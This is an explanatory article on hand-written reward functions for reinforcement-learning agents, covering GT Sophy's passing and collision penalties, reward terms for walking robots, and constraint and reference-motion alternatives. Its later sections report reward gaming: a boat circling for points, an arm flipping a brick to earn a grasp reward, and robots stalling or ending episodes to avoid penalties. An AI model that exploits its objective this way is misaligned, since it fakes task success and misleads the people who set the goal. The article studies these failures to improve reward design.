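$$R_{\text{pass}} = \sum_i (d_i - d'_i)\,\max\big(n(d_i),\, n(d'_i)\big)$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance along the track from the agent to opponent $i$, and it is negative once the opponent is behind. The function $n$ is 1 if the opponent is no more than 40 metres ahead or 20 metres behind, and 0 otherwise. At GT Sophy's weight of half a point per metre, moving from 10 metres behind a car to 20 metres ahead earns 15 points. In the example, this raises the acceptable risk of an accident to about 6.6%.

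The bonus is symmetric, so the agent loses as much when an opponent gains ground on it as it earns when it gains ground itself. If only gains counted, it could keep earning reward by dropping back and catching up again, as the bicycle did by riding in circles. The loss also gives the agent a reason to defend its position. The maximum in the formula prevents the same exploit at the edge of the zone. Without it, an agent could move from 41 to 39 metres behind a car, collect 2 metres' worth of bonus, fall back to 41 without a penalty, and repeat.

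This is close to potential-based shaping, but the formula has no discount factor, so it can change which policy is best. If following was the best policy under the progress reward, exact potential-based shaping would have kept it the best. Under GT Sophy's formula, ground that the agent gains and keeps adds to its return. The agent still gets less from repeatedly gaining and losing ground than from keeping it. Gaining 10 metres and keeping them is worth 5 points, while gaining them, losing them 6.6 seconds later and repeating the cycle forever is worth about 3.3.

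Wurman and colleagues measured the effect of the passing bonus in races between two teams of four cars. The teams split 39 points according to finishing position, so 19.5 is a draw. Against a slightly weaker version of GT Sophy, agents trained with the full set-up scored 19.73 and agents trained without the passing bonus scored 14.88. Removing the practice scenarios for slipstreaming, in which a car uses the reduced air resistance behind another to pass it, lowered the score much less, to 18.57.

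The bonus also created a new incentive to cut corners, since leaving the track can put a car ahead of its rivals. The team switched the bonus off in Sarthe's first and last chicanes, but they told Nature's reviewers that the October agent still tried ill-advised passes in the final chicane. It was penalized for one, although it could have overtaken later in the race.

GT Sophy also tends to pass at the first opportunity on a straight, sometimes leaving the other driver enough room to use the slipstream and pass it back. An experienced driver would often follow and wait for a better moment. Christian Gerdes, one of the reviewers, noticed that three copies racing one another in July had fallen behind the cars ahead. He attributed this to the short period over which training judged the passing reward, which is consistent with the discount factor.

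### Penalising collisions

Racing rules allow some contact. Human stewards judge each incident and decide who deserves a penalty, based partly on how the contact affected the cars immediately afterwards. The game signals to the agent when two cars touch, but not whether anyone was at fault. One reviewer suggested that the discussion of etiquette simply meant that certain collisions were not allowed. The team replied that the criteria are imprecise and that whether a collision is acceptable depends on the context.

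Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes the team's attempts to write a collision penalty. The team first penalised every collision. In tests against skilled players at Polyphony Digital, the agent sometimes braked around other cars or gave way when they approached. It received the same penalty whoever had caused the collision, so avoiding other cars was often better than racing them. To show the effect more clearly, the team trained an agent with very large penalties. It pulled over to the side of the road, waited for everyone to pass, and then drove alone.

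Next they tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused. They considered training a classifier to assign blame, but had too few labelled collisions, so they wrote rules by hand, using the examples they had and conversations with stewards. They tried several variations, and each time the agent found a way to hit an opponent without a penalty. Pushing a rival aside can gain the agent both progress and a passing bonus, so training favours any contact that the rules leave unpenalised.

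Just over a week before the first public event, which was held on 2 July 2021, the team tested its latest agents against some of Polyphony Digital's best drivers. The agents pushed opponents out of the way by crashing into them and blocked too aggressively when others tried to pass. The testers warned that the agents would be thrown out of the real event for poor sportsmanship.

In the remaining week, the team changed the reward and trained new agents. They brought back a small penalty for any contact, which left no collision free, and added larger penalties for clearer faults:

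- The any-collision penalty is a fixed amount for every decision step in which the agent is touching another car.
- The rear-end penalty applies when the agent hits a car in front. It grows with the square of the difference in velocity, so doubling the closing speed quadruples it. Such bumps often made other drivers lose control.
- The unsporting-collision penalty is a further fixed amount, used only at Sarthe. It applies when the agent rear-ends or sideswipes a car on a straight, or collides in a bend, unless an opponent hit it from behind there. At Sarthe, simply raising the any-collision penalty had made the agent very timid.

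At the July event, GT Sophy's four cars received two collision infractions and one warning, and the human drivers received one infraction. The humans won by 86 points to 70. The blog post presents this as a happy ending to the week, but the team's reply to the reviewers describes the July agent as timid around other cars. According to the reply, the agent slowed down and moved over at one point at Sarthe to let a human driver pass.

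GT Sophy won the October rematch 104–52, but it received two penalties for excessive contact in the race at Sarthe, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings. These numbers are too small to judge which team drove more fairly.

A penalty for any contact worked in October, although the same idea had failed in the first tests. The team gives two reasons, neither of them about the reward. A poor driver can avoid collisions only by staying away from other cars, but the later agents could race close to them safely because they had larger networks, better training and better information about those cars. They had also practised against better-chosen opponents.

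An experiment supports this. The team trained five agents from scratch against each of three groups of opponents, then raced them against the October GT Sophy. Agents that had met only the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions because they had seen too little variety. Agents trained against aggressive drivers learned to keep away from other cars and were not very competitive. Agents trained against a mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved earlier agents did best on both team score and collisions. Training only against copies of GT Sophy would not have been enough, because a human may brake for a corner slightly earlier than a copy would, and a car following too closely then hits the human from behind.

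Wurman and colleagues also tested the collision penalties by removing them. They plotted team score against "questionable collisions", a rough count of contacts that might deserve a penalty. Removing only the any-collision penalty made the agents notably more aggressive, as did removing all the collision penalties. Test drivers and stewards judged both versions much too unsportsmanlike.

### The weights

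*Event Tables for Efficient Experience Replay* lists the weights from the original work for racing at Sarthe and for the solo terms at Maggiore. A dash means the term was not part of that set-up.

| Term | Sarthe, racing | Maggiore, solo | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course progress | 1 | 1 | A fixed time cost did not teach the agent to finish a lap |
| Off course, speed squared | – | 0.01 | Cutting corners |
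| Off course, speed | 5 | – | Cutting corners, where squared speeds grew too large |
| Wall contact | 0.1 | 0.1 | Hitting walls |
| Tyre slip, per tyre | – | 0.25 | Poor car control, which slowed learning |
| Passing | 0.5 | – | Following a fast opponent |
| Any collision | 4 | – | Loopholes in the rules about blame |
| Rear-end collision | 0.1 | – | Bumping cars from behind |
| Unsporting collision | 5 | – | Timidity when the any-collision penalty was raised |

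The weights are hard to compare directly because the terms use different units. Speed squared is large, so even a weight of 0.01 can produce a heavy penalty. Below 500 km/h, the Sarthe off-course penalty is larger than the Maggiore penalty at the same speed, but it grows more slowly as the car speeds up, which keeps the range of penalties narrower.

The weights are easier to read in metres. At 300 km/h the car covers about 8.3 metres per decision, which earns 8.3 points. Touching another car for one decision at Sarthe loses 4 points, about half of that progress, and gaining 8 metres on a rival makes up for it. If the contact also counts as unsporting, the penalty rises to 9 points, or 18 metres on a rival, and a rear-end collision adds more. Half a second of contact spans five decisions, so the penalty is five times as large. A weighted sum has to set how many metres offset a foul, though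 a steward would not trade one for the other.

Even in common units, a term's weight doesn't show how much it affects driving. A large penalty that the agent almost never risks may matter less than a small one that it faces in every corner. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that members of the team built to measure this effect. They trained the network to predict the future total of each reward term separately, then used these predictions to calculate each term's influence on the agent's choices. This helped them find problems in both the environments and the agents.

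### How the team chose which policy to race

Training did not produce a single finished driver. After the agent had stopped improving overall, its skills kept fluctuating, so one saved version might be slightly better at slipstreaming and slightly worse in a chicane. The team saved thousands of policies and chose among them in stages:

1. Each policy drove a race against other AI agents. Software kept those with the best combinations of lap time, off-course time and collisions.
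2. The remaining policies went through a fixed set of tests, including starts and slipstream passes. A committee studied the rankings, plots and videos, and picked a small group that looked both competitive and well behaved.
3. Each pair in this group raced several times, with the same scoring as the public event. The committee looked at the points and collisions and chose the finalists.
4. Polyphony Digital's test drivers raced against the finalists, and their opinions counted in the final decision.

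The reward therefore guided training, but people also judged sportsmanship directly before choosing a policy. The committee could reject a policy with a high return because of behavior in a video that no reward term measured.

The start at Sarthe was particularly difficult because eight cars accelerate from a standstill and reach a chicane almost at once. The team tried many variations of the reward before the test drivers accepted a starting policy. In October, GT Sophy used that policy for the first 2,100 metres and then switched to a slightly more competitive one. The copy that started in front still collided with a human driver in the first chicane and fell to last place, but it recovered and won the race.

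Screening by numbers also has limits. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (2025) describes a later agent that drives from camera images. Its developers chose a saved version that had spent less time in contact with other cars than the worst human result they had observed. In the evaluation, that version still had more contact than both the human champion and GT Sophy.

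### Later racing rewards and drones

When Polyphony Digital put GT Sophy into Gran Turismo 7, it wanted the agent to set an example of good racing style. The original off-course penalty followed the game's own definition and applied only when at least three tyres were out of bounds, and GT Sophy sometimes drove with two tyres on the grass. Peter Wurman told Digital Trends that this was legal but not something a driver could do in a real race car. The designers found that they wanted something stricter, so they encouraged the agent to stay within the lines.

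*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) uses the newer reward as a benchmark for a system that writes rewards automatically. This reward penalises the agent for steering and for letting even one tyre leave the course. For collisions, the team returned to including a penalty that depends on fault, but kept the constant penalty for any contact.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) lists a simpler default reward for Gran Turismo 7, with weights of 1 for progress, 0.5 for overtaking and −0.5 for collisions. The collision term multiplies the collision weight by the squared difference between the two cars' velocities. A car that pushes against another at the same velocity therefore receives almost no penalty, whereas GT Sophy's any-collision penalty covers this contact. The researchers learned the collision and overtaking weights instead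 of setting them by hand, to make the agent more aggressive or more timid.

Drone racing needed fewer reward terms. In 2023, Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich described Swift, a drone that won 15 of 25 races against three human champions on a real indoor course. Its reward function gave credit for progress towards the next gate and penalised crashes and abrupt commands. It also included a small bonus for keeping the next gate in the camera's view, because the drone used the gates to work out its position.

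Swift's reward had no terms for passing or courtesy. The drone flew the course as fast as it could regardless of where its opponent was, while a human pilot with a comfortable lead could slow down and take fewer risks. The contrast with GT Sophy suggests that much of the difficulty came from the etiquette of racing close to people rather than from speed. Swift also had to control a physical machine, which GT Sophy never did.

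### What one team's account can establish

Sony AI's account is good evidence that particular failures can happen. When the team trained an agent with very large collision penalties, the agent pulled over. When they wrote rules about blame, test drivers saw the resulting agents push other cars aside. One clear case is enough reason for designers to check for such behaviour, but it does not show how often other teams would encounter it.

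The account gives weaker evidence about what fixed the failures. Between July and October, the team changed the rewards, network, practice scenarios and opponents, so the better result doesn't show how much the reward contributed. Removing one reward term at a time is more informative, but the demands of training limited most of these comparisons to five runs per version, fewer than the 8 to 16 a reviewer had requested. The comparisons also began from a finished system, so they show that removing the passing bonus harms an agent built around it, but a different design might not have needed one.

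The team chose many of its settings by trial and error and does not claim that its weights were the best available. It told the reviewers only that the values were "sufficiently good". Its posts describe the rejected rules about blame in general terms but omit the formulas, so other researchers cannot test whether a small correction would have closed the loopholes.

Another reviewer objected that human expertise had gone into every part of the project, including the reward, the practice opponents and the choice of the final policy. The team agreed that the project had needed human judgement, because sportsmanship has no precise definition and people drive differently from the agents used in training. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) still describes sportsmanship as the hardest problem the team faced.

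## Case reports from walking robots and robot hands

GT Sophy raced in the same simulator it had trained in. A walking robot, by contrast, usually trains in simulation and then has to work with real motors and ground, where a jerky command shakes a joint and a dragging foot catches on a step. Rewards for legged robots therefore include many terms for how the robot moves, as well as terms for where it goes.

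### One step of a walking reward

*Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation Using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the weights of a 16-term reward for a small humanoid. The table applies those weights to invented measurements for a single step of a clumsy early walk. The robot has been told to walk straight ahead at 0.5 metres per second.

| Term | Weight | Example measurement | Contribution |
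|---|---|---|---|
| Matching commanded velocity, e^(−error) | 2 | error of 0.1 m/s | +1.81 |
| Matching commanded turn, e^(−error/2) | 1 | error of 0.2 rad/s | +0.90 |
| Foot clearance, near 1 when feet are about 4 cm up | 1 | 0.92 | +0.92 |
| Gait timing | 0.75 | 0.6 | +0.45 |
| Body rocking | −2 | 0.3 rad/s | −0.60 |
| Size of the action | −0.125 | 3.2 | −0.40 |
| Body tilt | −5 | 0.05 (about 3°) | −0.25 |
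| Foot tilt | −5 | 0.04 | −0.20 |
| Joints away from their default angles | −0.125 | 1.6 rad in total | −0.20 |
| Change in action since the last step | −0.15 | 1.2 | −0.18 |
| Foot slip | −2 | 0.05 m/s | −0.10 |
| Joint torque | −0.002 | 30 N·m in total | −0.06 |
| Joint speed | −0.002 | 20 rad/s in total | −0.04 |
| Joint acceleration | −0.000025 | 800 rad/s² in total | −0.02 |
| Joint past its limit | −10 | none | 0 |
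| Fall (arm, body or head touches something) | −10 | none | 0 |

The positive terms add up to 4.08 and the penalties to 2.05, so the step's total reward is 2.03. The largest term is for matching the commanded velocity, while those for torque, joint speed and joint acceleration contribute very little. The penalty for a fall is about equal to the reward from five such steps, and a fall also ends the episode, so the robot loses any later reward.

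A reward term can be large without having much influence on what the robot does. The foot clearance term adds 0.92 here, but most of that is a constant the robot receives whatever it does. The formula takes heights in metres, so raising the feet by 4 centimetres changes the term by at most 15%.

A robot that ignores the command and stands still has a velocity error of 0.5, which still earns 1.21. It also earns 1 for not turning and about 0.85 for foot clearance, and its only penalty is about 0.05 for the torque needed to stay upright. Standing still therefore earns about 3.0, a point more than the clumsy walk. A walk with half the penalties would earn slightly more than standing, but the robot has to walk clumsily before it can learn to walk that well.

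The miniature humanoid's reward has no term for how long each foot stays in the air, though many other rewards do. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, included one in a nine-term reward for ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a dog. The term is the time each foot spends off the ground minus half a second, so quick shuffling steps lose reward and long ones gain it. *SP-HLM* (2026) uses a version that is never positive. It penalizes a foot for landing too early, and the penalty falls to zero at 0.8 seconds, so the robot gains nothing by holding a leg up for longer.

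Designers also handle falls differently. Rudin and colleagues reset a fallen robot without a penalty, so it loses only the rewards it would have earned later. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, gave ANYmal a fixed penalty of 1 for falling. Only the ratios between terms matter, so they kept that number fixed and tuned the other weights. They also had to change the shape of the velocity-tracking term. If the penalty for a velocity error grows without limit, a robot that has just started learning is penalized so heavily that it scores better by falling over and ending the episode. They used a bell-shaped curve instead, which flattens out for large errors.

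### How the terms accumulate

Rudin and colleagues wanted simple rewards that did not prescribe a gait. Their simulated ANYmal always learned to trot, but it often dragged a leg or held its body unreasonably high or low. They had to tune the reward weights before the policy was fit for the real robot. The same reward worked for an older ANYmal and for one carrying an arm. For the Unitree A1, which weighs a quarter as much, they reduced the torque penalty. The two-legged robot Cassie walked only after they added a reward for standing on one foot.

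Other published reward terms have similar histories. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) penalises having both feet off the ground, because early in training a policy may hop repeatedly instead of walking. *Echo in the Steps* (2026), which trains a humanoid for parkour, penalises bringing the feet within 12 centimetres of each other. *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (2025) uses 14 reward terms for a four-legged robot and 16 for a humanoid, whose arms needed restraining. Once the controller worked, the researchers ran a second stage of training with extra penalties on joint movement while standing, to improve the transfer to hardware.

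Few papers record the sequence of revisions to a reward, but *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) does so for a small simulated task. A four-legged robot had to move forward at over 1 metre per second with little torque. Trained on those two rewards alone, it knocked its body and shanks against things, slid its feet and did not trot. The researchers added a penalty for each fault and adjusted the penalty's weight until the fault went away.

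| Revision | Change | Velocity reward | Unwanted contact | Foot slip, m/s | Gait mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.94 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| 1 | Contact weight 1 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| 2 | Contact weight 100 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 2.10 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Contact weight 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 1.23 | 0.49 |
| 4 | Slip weight 1 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.28 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Slip weight 100 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
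| 6 | Slip weight 10,000 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 7 | Slip weight 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 8 | Gait weight 100 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| 9 | Gait weight 10,000 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The reward terms interfere with one another. At revision 2, nearly eliminating the unwanted contacts more than doubled the foot slip. At revision 6, the heavy slip penalty made the robot slow down, and at revision 9 the correct gait again reduced its speed somewhat. The demonstration may overstate the difficulty, because it comes from people promoting an alternative and an experienced engineer might have started from better weights. But it covers only three faults in an easy task.

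Published tuning times for real projects vary widely. Kim and colleagues write that tuning a legged robot's reward often takes several months. Hwangbo and colleagues put it at about two days for walking, for someone who understands both the task and reinforcement learning. Teaching ANYmal to get up after a fall took about a week. Standing up was no harder to learn than walking, but the team revised the cost function several times to prevent hard impacts, fast leg swings and collisions with fragile parts. The person training it had also never worked with a real robot.

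Reward weights tuned for one robot may not suit another. Kim and colleagues tuned a conventional twelve-term reward for Raibo, a four-legged robot, and then used it to train an ANYmal about twice as heavy. They changed only the torque weight, which they scaled by mass. The ANYmal followed commands poorly and moved its joints far from their normal range. The term that had kept Raibo's joints near their default angles was too small relative to the others on the ANYmal.

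Reward weights are also specific to a learning algorithm. In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) used a reward that gave a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid a natural walk when trained with PPO. With their own faster algorithm, FastTD3, the same reward produced arm movements too abrupt for the policy to be used on a robot. Stronger penalties gave FastTD3 a smooth gait, but when they trained PPO on the revised reward, it learned slowly and the robot walked too slowly to be useful. They conclude that the return may not show whether a policy is useful in practice.

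### Raising the penalties gradually

The robot that earns more by standing still is a real problem. Hwangbo and colleagues found that light penalties on torque and joint speed gave unnatural motion, while heavy ones gave a robot that just stood there. They solved it by multiplying every penalty by a factor $k$ that starts at 0.3 and rises towards 1 as training goes on:

$$k_{j+1} = k_j^{\,0.997}$$

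The factor on the penalties reaches 0.41 after 100 rounds of training, 0.76 after 500 and 0.94 after 1,000. The task terms keep their full weight throughout. In the miniature humanoid example, a factor of 0.3 raises the reward for the clumsy walk to 3.47 per step, against 3.05 for standing still. Training now favors walking, and by the time the penalties are large, the robot walks well enough that walking still scores higher than standing still.

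Later versions tie the penalties to the robot's progress. *Hold My Beer* (2025) trains a humanoid to walk while keeping its hand steady. Its penalty factor starts at 0.5, grows by 0.01% at each adjustment when episodes last longer than 2.1 seconds, and shrinks by the same proportion when they last less than 0.4 seconds. *Shape Your Body* (2026), whose reward has 23 terms, scales its penalties in a similar way and also sets the main sum to zero whenever it would be negative. This means a robot can never gain by falling over to avoid further negative rewards, but once the sum is at zero, moving even worse brings no extra penalty.

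The support for this remedy is mostly engineers' experience, and engineers do not all change the balance in the same direction. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a 17-term humanoid reward, raises the weight on forward speed from 1 to 3 and the weight on walking straight from 1.5 to 3, and keeps the listed penalties fixed.

### Limits in place of weights

Engineers know roughly how much foot slip is acceptable, but to set a reward weight on slip they must decide how much slip to accept for a given gain in speed, which no engineer knows in advance. Kim and colleagues therefore kept three reward terms, for following commands, saving torque and moving smoothly, and turned everything else into 11 constraints. Some cap how often an event may happen, such as contact between the ground and any part of the robot other than its feet. Others cap an average, such as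 the speed of a foot while it is on the ground, which must average no more than 0.2 metres per second.

Training then maximises

$$J(\pi) + \frac{1}{t}\sum_k \log\big(d_k - J_k(\pi)\big)$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return, $J_k(\pi)$ is how much it accumulates of the $k$-th unwanted quantity, $d_k$ is the limit, and $t$ is a constant, set to 100. The logarithm falls steeply as a policy approaches a limit. With a margin of 1, the pressure to reduce the unwanted quantity is 0.01 per unit, and with a margin of 0.01 it is 1 per unit. A constraint that the robot satisfies comfortably thus has almost no effect, so engineers needn't remove it. An untrained policy breaks many of the limits, where the logarithm is undefined. The method temporarily moves each broken limit to just above the policy's current level and tightens it as the policy improves.

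On the small trotting task, three constraints replaced the nine revisions, and each worked at the first setting tried. The final policy had a velocity reward of 0.92, compared with 0.87 for the weighted version, and slipped slightly less. The team used the full method to train six four-legged robots and one humanoid, weighing 11 to 135 kilograms, and changed only one of the three reward weights, the one for torque. They also ran two of the robots outdoors. In 25 minutes of data from Raibo, joint angles were outside their permitted range 0.7% of the time, within the 2.5% limit.

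Constraints did not reduce the number of things the engineers had to specify. The three rewards and 11 constraints make 14 items, while the earlier rewards the paper lists have between 6 and 14 terms. The team still had to adjust several limits to the size of each robot, and set the humanoid's hip range by hand after watching online videos. The advantage of a limit is that it has a physical unit and often comes straight from the robot's specifications. Raibo followed commands more closely when trained with the tuned twelve-term reward than with constraints, with an error of 0.359 against 0.498. Changing the formula for the tracking reward and retuning two weights reduced the constrained version's error to 0.367.

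### Copying a reference motion

Much of a long reward describes what walking looks like, and recorded motion can supply that description instead. In *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026), five of the eight reward terms measure how closely the robot's height, body positions, rotations and speeds match a reference motion. For positions, an error of 10 centimetres scores 0.89 out of 1 and one of 30 centimetres scores 0.37. The other three terms penalise abrupt actions and joints past their limits, and reward staying up.

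A second method rewards a general style without requiring the robot to follow a particular clip. A neural network called a discriminator learns to distinguish the robot's movements from the reference movements, and the robot earns reward for movements the network can't distinguish from the reference. *T-GMP* (2026) reports that this makes a humanoid's training much less sensitive to the other reward weights, so one set can be reused in later runs with minimal changes. *Learning Natural and Robust Hexapod Locomotion over Complex Terrains via Motion Priors* (2025) removed the style reward from a six-legged robot, which then veered away from the commanded direction.

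*OmniRetarget* (2025) converts human movements into reference motions for a humanoid while preserving contact with objects and the ground. It argues that many extra reward terms in earlier work, including ones for how long the feet stay in the air, compensated for reference errors such as sliding or floating feet. With clean references, it needed only five terms, and the policies worked on a real robot without tuning. It followed the example of BeyondMimic, a 2025 motion-tracking method with a deliberately short reward.

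The number of terms can grow again, though. *SP-HLM* started from BeyondMimic's reward, added tracking for the wrists and ankles and penalties for unwanted foot motion, and ended with 14 terms. Kim and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that a robot trained this way can produce only the kinds of motion in its data.

### Fewer terms and more simulation

The strongest recent case for short rewards comes from *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, by Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025). They note that humanoid rewards often have more than 20 terms, and they add a term only when it is necessary. Their walking reward, which by their count has fewer than ten terms, covers following the commanded speed and turn, foot height, default posture, foot placement, staying up, keeping the torso upright and smooth actions. With this reward, two types of humanoid robot learned to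 walk on rough ground in 15 minutes on one graphics card. The simulator ran thousands of robots at once, varied their mass, friction and motor response, and pushed them repeatedly. The team ran policies from this work on real robots, and found that nearly the same reward worked for both types of robot and for three learning algorithms, including PPO.

Other parts of the set-up partly replace the missing reward terms. The training software mirrors the robot's experience from left to right, which encourages a symmetrical walk without a symmetry reward. An episode ends when anything but a foot touches the ground. A fifth of the commands are to stand still, so the robot doesn't march on the spot. The penalties also increase during training. These are all design decisions, but none needs a weight that trades off against the others.

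The experiments compare algorithms and settings under the same short reward. They do not include a 20-term reward trained the same way, so they show that a short reward can be enough, but not that a long one would have done worse. Fast training may matter as much as a short reward. Rudin and colleagues trained ANYmal in under 20 minutes, and used the quick turnaround to run many trials and remove what their set-up did not need.

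### Rewarding a robot hand in stages

A walking robot has to satisfy all the terms of its reward at once, while an arm picking up an object has to complete steps in order. The arm's reward is usually divided into stages, as robosuite's lifting reward is for reaching, gripping and lifting. The reward for a stage needn't match its difficulty. In robosuite, gripping the cube adds only a quarter as much reward as reaching it, although an untrained arm rarely grips the cube.

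The reward terms accumulate for a different reason than in walking. Each stage of the task needs its own term to keep the robot from stopping there or taking a shortcut. Slow training also makes trial and error take much longer. Rudin and colleagues note that OpenAI's training of a robot hand to turn a block took up to 14 days. At 14 days each, nine revisions would take four months, compared with three hours for their ANYmal robot.

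Reference motion can replace the stages. The humanoid in *OmniRetarget* handles objects without rewards for reaching or gripping. Its reward depends on how closely its body and the object match their reference motions, with the same settings for both. The policy isn't told where the object is, so it relies on the object being where the reference motion places it.

### Are the extra terms necessary?

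One view is that a robot's reward has many terms because good walking has many requirements. The main evidence comes from removing terms. *Gait in Eight* (2025) trained a four-legged robot on real hardware and found that adding penalties to the tracking terms halved the number of falls during training at the same target speed. In *PGTT* (2025), removing a reward for the timing of foot movements cut a simulated robot's success rate on stairs from 83.4% to 75.5%.

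The same kind of experiment also shows that some terms have little effect. In *PGTT*, a penalty for feet that brush a step in mid-swing raised success by 0.8 percentage points. In *Acrobotics* (2025), which trains four-legged robots for parkour, removing the penalty on changes in torque made a negligible difference, probably because its weight was a million times smaller than the weight on changes in action. But *Acrobotics* also notes that some terms are there to make the motion look natural, which a completion score can't measure.

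The opposing view is that extra reward terms make up for a weak learner, a crude simulator or poor data. *OmniRetarget* and Seo and colleagues give good examples of terms that became unnecessary once something else improved. But the earlier result in *FastTD3* counts against this view, because the faster learner needed stronger penalties than PPO did. A better algorithm can remove the need for guidance and still find movements that the engineers failed to forbid.

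Both views are partly right, because they describe different reward terms. Better data, faster simulation and reference motions have replaced the terms that help the robot discover how to walk. Terms that encode hardware requirements are harder to drop. The eight-term motion-tracking reward and the 15-minute walking reward both still penalise abrupt actions. Unless the simulator models overheating and wear, nothing else in training discourages the policy from straining the motors.

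## Recorded failures of hand-written rewards and how they grow with stronger learners

The teams that trained GT Sophy and the walking robots found and replaced most of their bad rewards during development. Researchers have also collected failures from many unrelated projects. Most of these failures have one of a few causes, and each cause requires a different fix.

### Side rewards worth more than the goal

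In CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, players score points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on this score. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle repeatedly, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than a boat can by completing the course normally.

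OpenAI's researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. It probably does for people, who already intend to race, but the agent had only the score. The same fault sent the bicycle round in circles. The researchers suggest imitating human players, asking people for feedback and learning from many similar games, but they don't report fixing the agent. GT Sophy's progress reward would close this loophole, since a boat that returns to where it started has made no progress.

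A side reward can also stop an agent partway through a task. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. While designing the reward, they saw an agent that would not stack the bricks, because the grasping reward would stop before the stacking reward began. Their simplest shaped reward gave 0.25 per step for holding the brick up and 1 per step for a finished stack, so the arm faced the same choice as in the cube example.

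Popov and colleagues got past this stage by adding a reward that rose as the arm carried the brick towards its place on the stack. They also trained the arm without intermediate rewards by starting each episode at a random point along the path of a controller that could already do the task. The arm then often began close to success and could learn from a reward for success alone, which it had failed to do from the usual starting position. Training took the equivalent of less than an hour on 16 robots. This method requires a controller or human demonstrator that can already stack bricks.

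### Measures satisfied in the wrong way

The stacking project also produced the flipped brick, one of the field's most retold failures. The agent was meant to receive the grasping reward when the brick was at least 3 centimetres above the table, which should be possible only if the arm is holding it. In one version, the software measured from the wrong point on the brick, and the agent earned the reward by turning the brick over. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) identifies that point as the bottom face, which ends up on top when the brick is upside down.

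Popov and colleagues don't describe the repair. Measuring the height of the brick's middle would work, because flipping the brick doesn't change that height. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a full description of a stacked brick would also require its top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick.

A measure can also be too forgiving. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, trained a simulated humanoid with the usual bell-shaped reward for matching a commanded speed. When the command was to stand still, the robot crept forward. For a zero command the reward is

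$$e^{-v^2/\sigma^2}$$

where $v$ is the robot's speed and $\sigma$ is 0.5, so drifting at 0.2 metres per second still earns 0.85 out of 1. The curve is flat at its peak, and the loss from a small drift grows with the square of the speed. If drifting helps the robot at all, for instance by making balance easier, that benefit can grow in direct proportion to speed, and at low enough speeds it always outweighs the loss. Bora added a cost of 1.5 times the speed whenever the command was zero, and the drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second.

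Bora also found this kind of error outside the reward. The training software made a leg-lifting exercise harder whenever the average joint error was below 0.25 radians. The robot kept both feet on the ground, and its lifting hip missed the target by 59 degrees, or about 1 radian. But the error averaged only 0.06 to 0.07 radians over all the joints and the whole motion, so the exercise got harder at every check. Bora recommends checking the largest error and whether the foot leaves the ground.

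### Penalties that favour waiting or stopping

One version of GT Sophy learned to pull over because its collision penalties were heavy. Penalties can also lead a robot to delay. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, a 2022 paper on legged robots, the robot received its reward for reaching a target only at the end of the episode, but it was penalized throughout for torque, collisions and abrupt movements. Walking incurred larger penalties than standing, so the robot learned to wait until the last moment and then run at the target.

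Discounting explains the delay. Suppose walking to the target takes 100 steps with a penalty of 1 point per step, standing has no penalty, and the discount factor is 0.99. The total discounted penalty is 63 points if the robot sets off at once and 8.5 if it sets off 200 steps later, and the reward at the end is the same. In this example, penalizing standing anywhere short of the target by more than about 0.63 points per step would remove the gain from waiting. The researchers also had to give the task reward over a period of time, because otherwise the robot learned to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment. A real robot that did this would crash, because there would be no reset to prevent it.

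Penalties can also make ending the episode worthwhile, as Hwangbo and colleagues found with ANYmal. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) examines the task of balancing a simulated pendulum upright. The controller received a penalty at each step, and the episode ended if the pendulum strayed too far. This created a false optimum in which the controller drove the pendulum out of bounds to stop the penalties from accumulating.

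The usual fix is a bonus for each step the agent stays up. This can backfire, as it did in the corridor, by favouring agents that delay the end of the episode. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) give the same warning in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. Another fix is the floor at zero used in *Shape Your Body* and in a task for the four-legged Go1 robot in *SafeExplorer* (2026).

### Outcomes left out of the reward

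Bora removed the penalty on twisting the waist from a humanoid's reward because the original settings came from a robot that turns at the hips. On rough ground, the humanoid then walked with its waist twisted to the 45-degree limit on every step. When no reward term covers a joint, even a slight advantage in one direction can push the joint to its limit.

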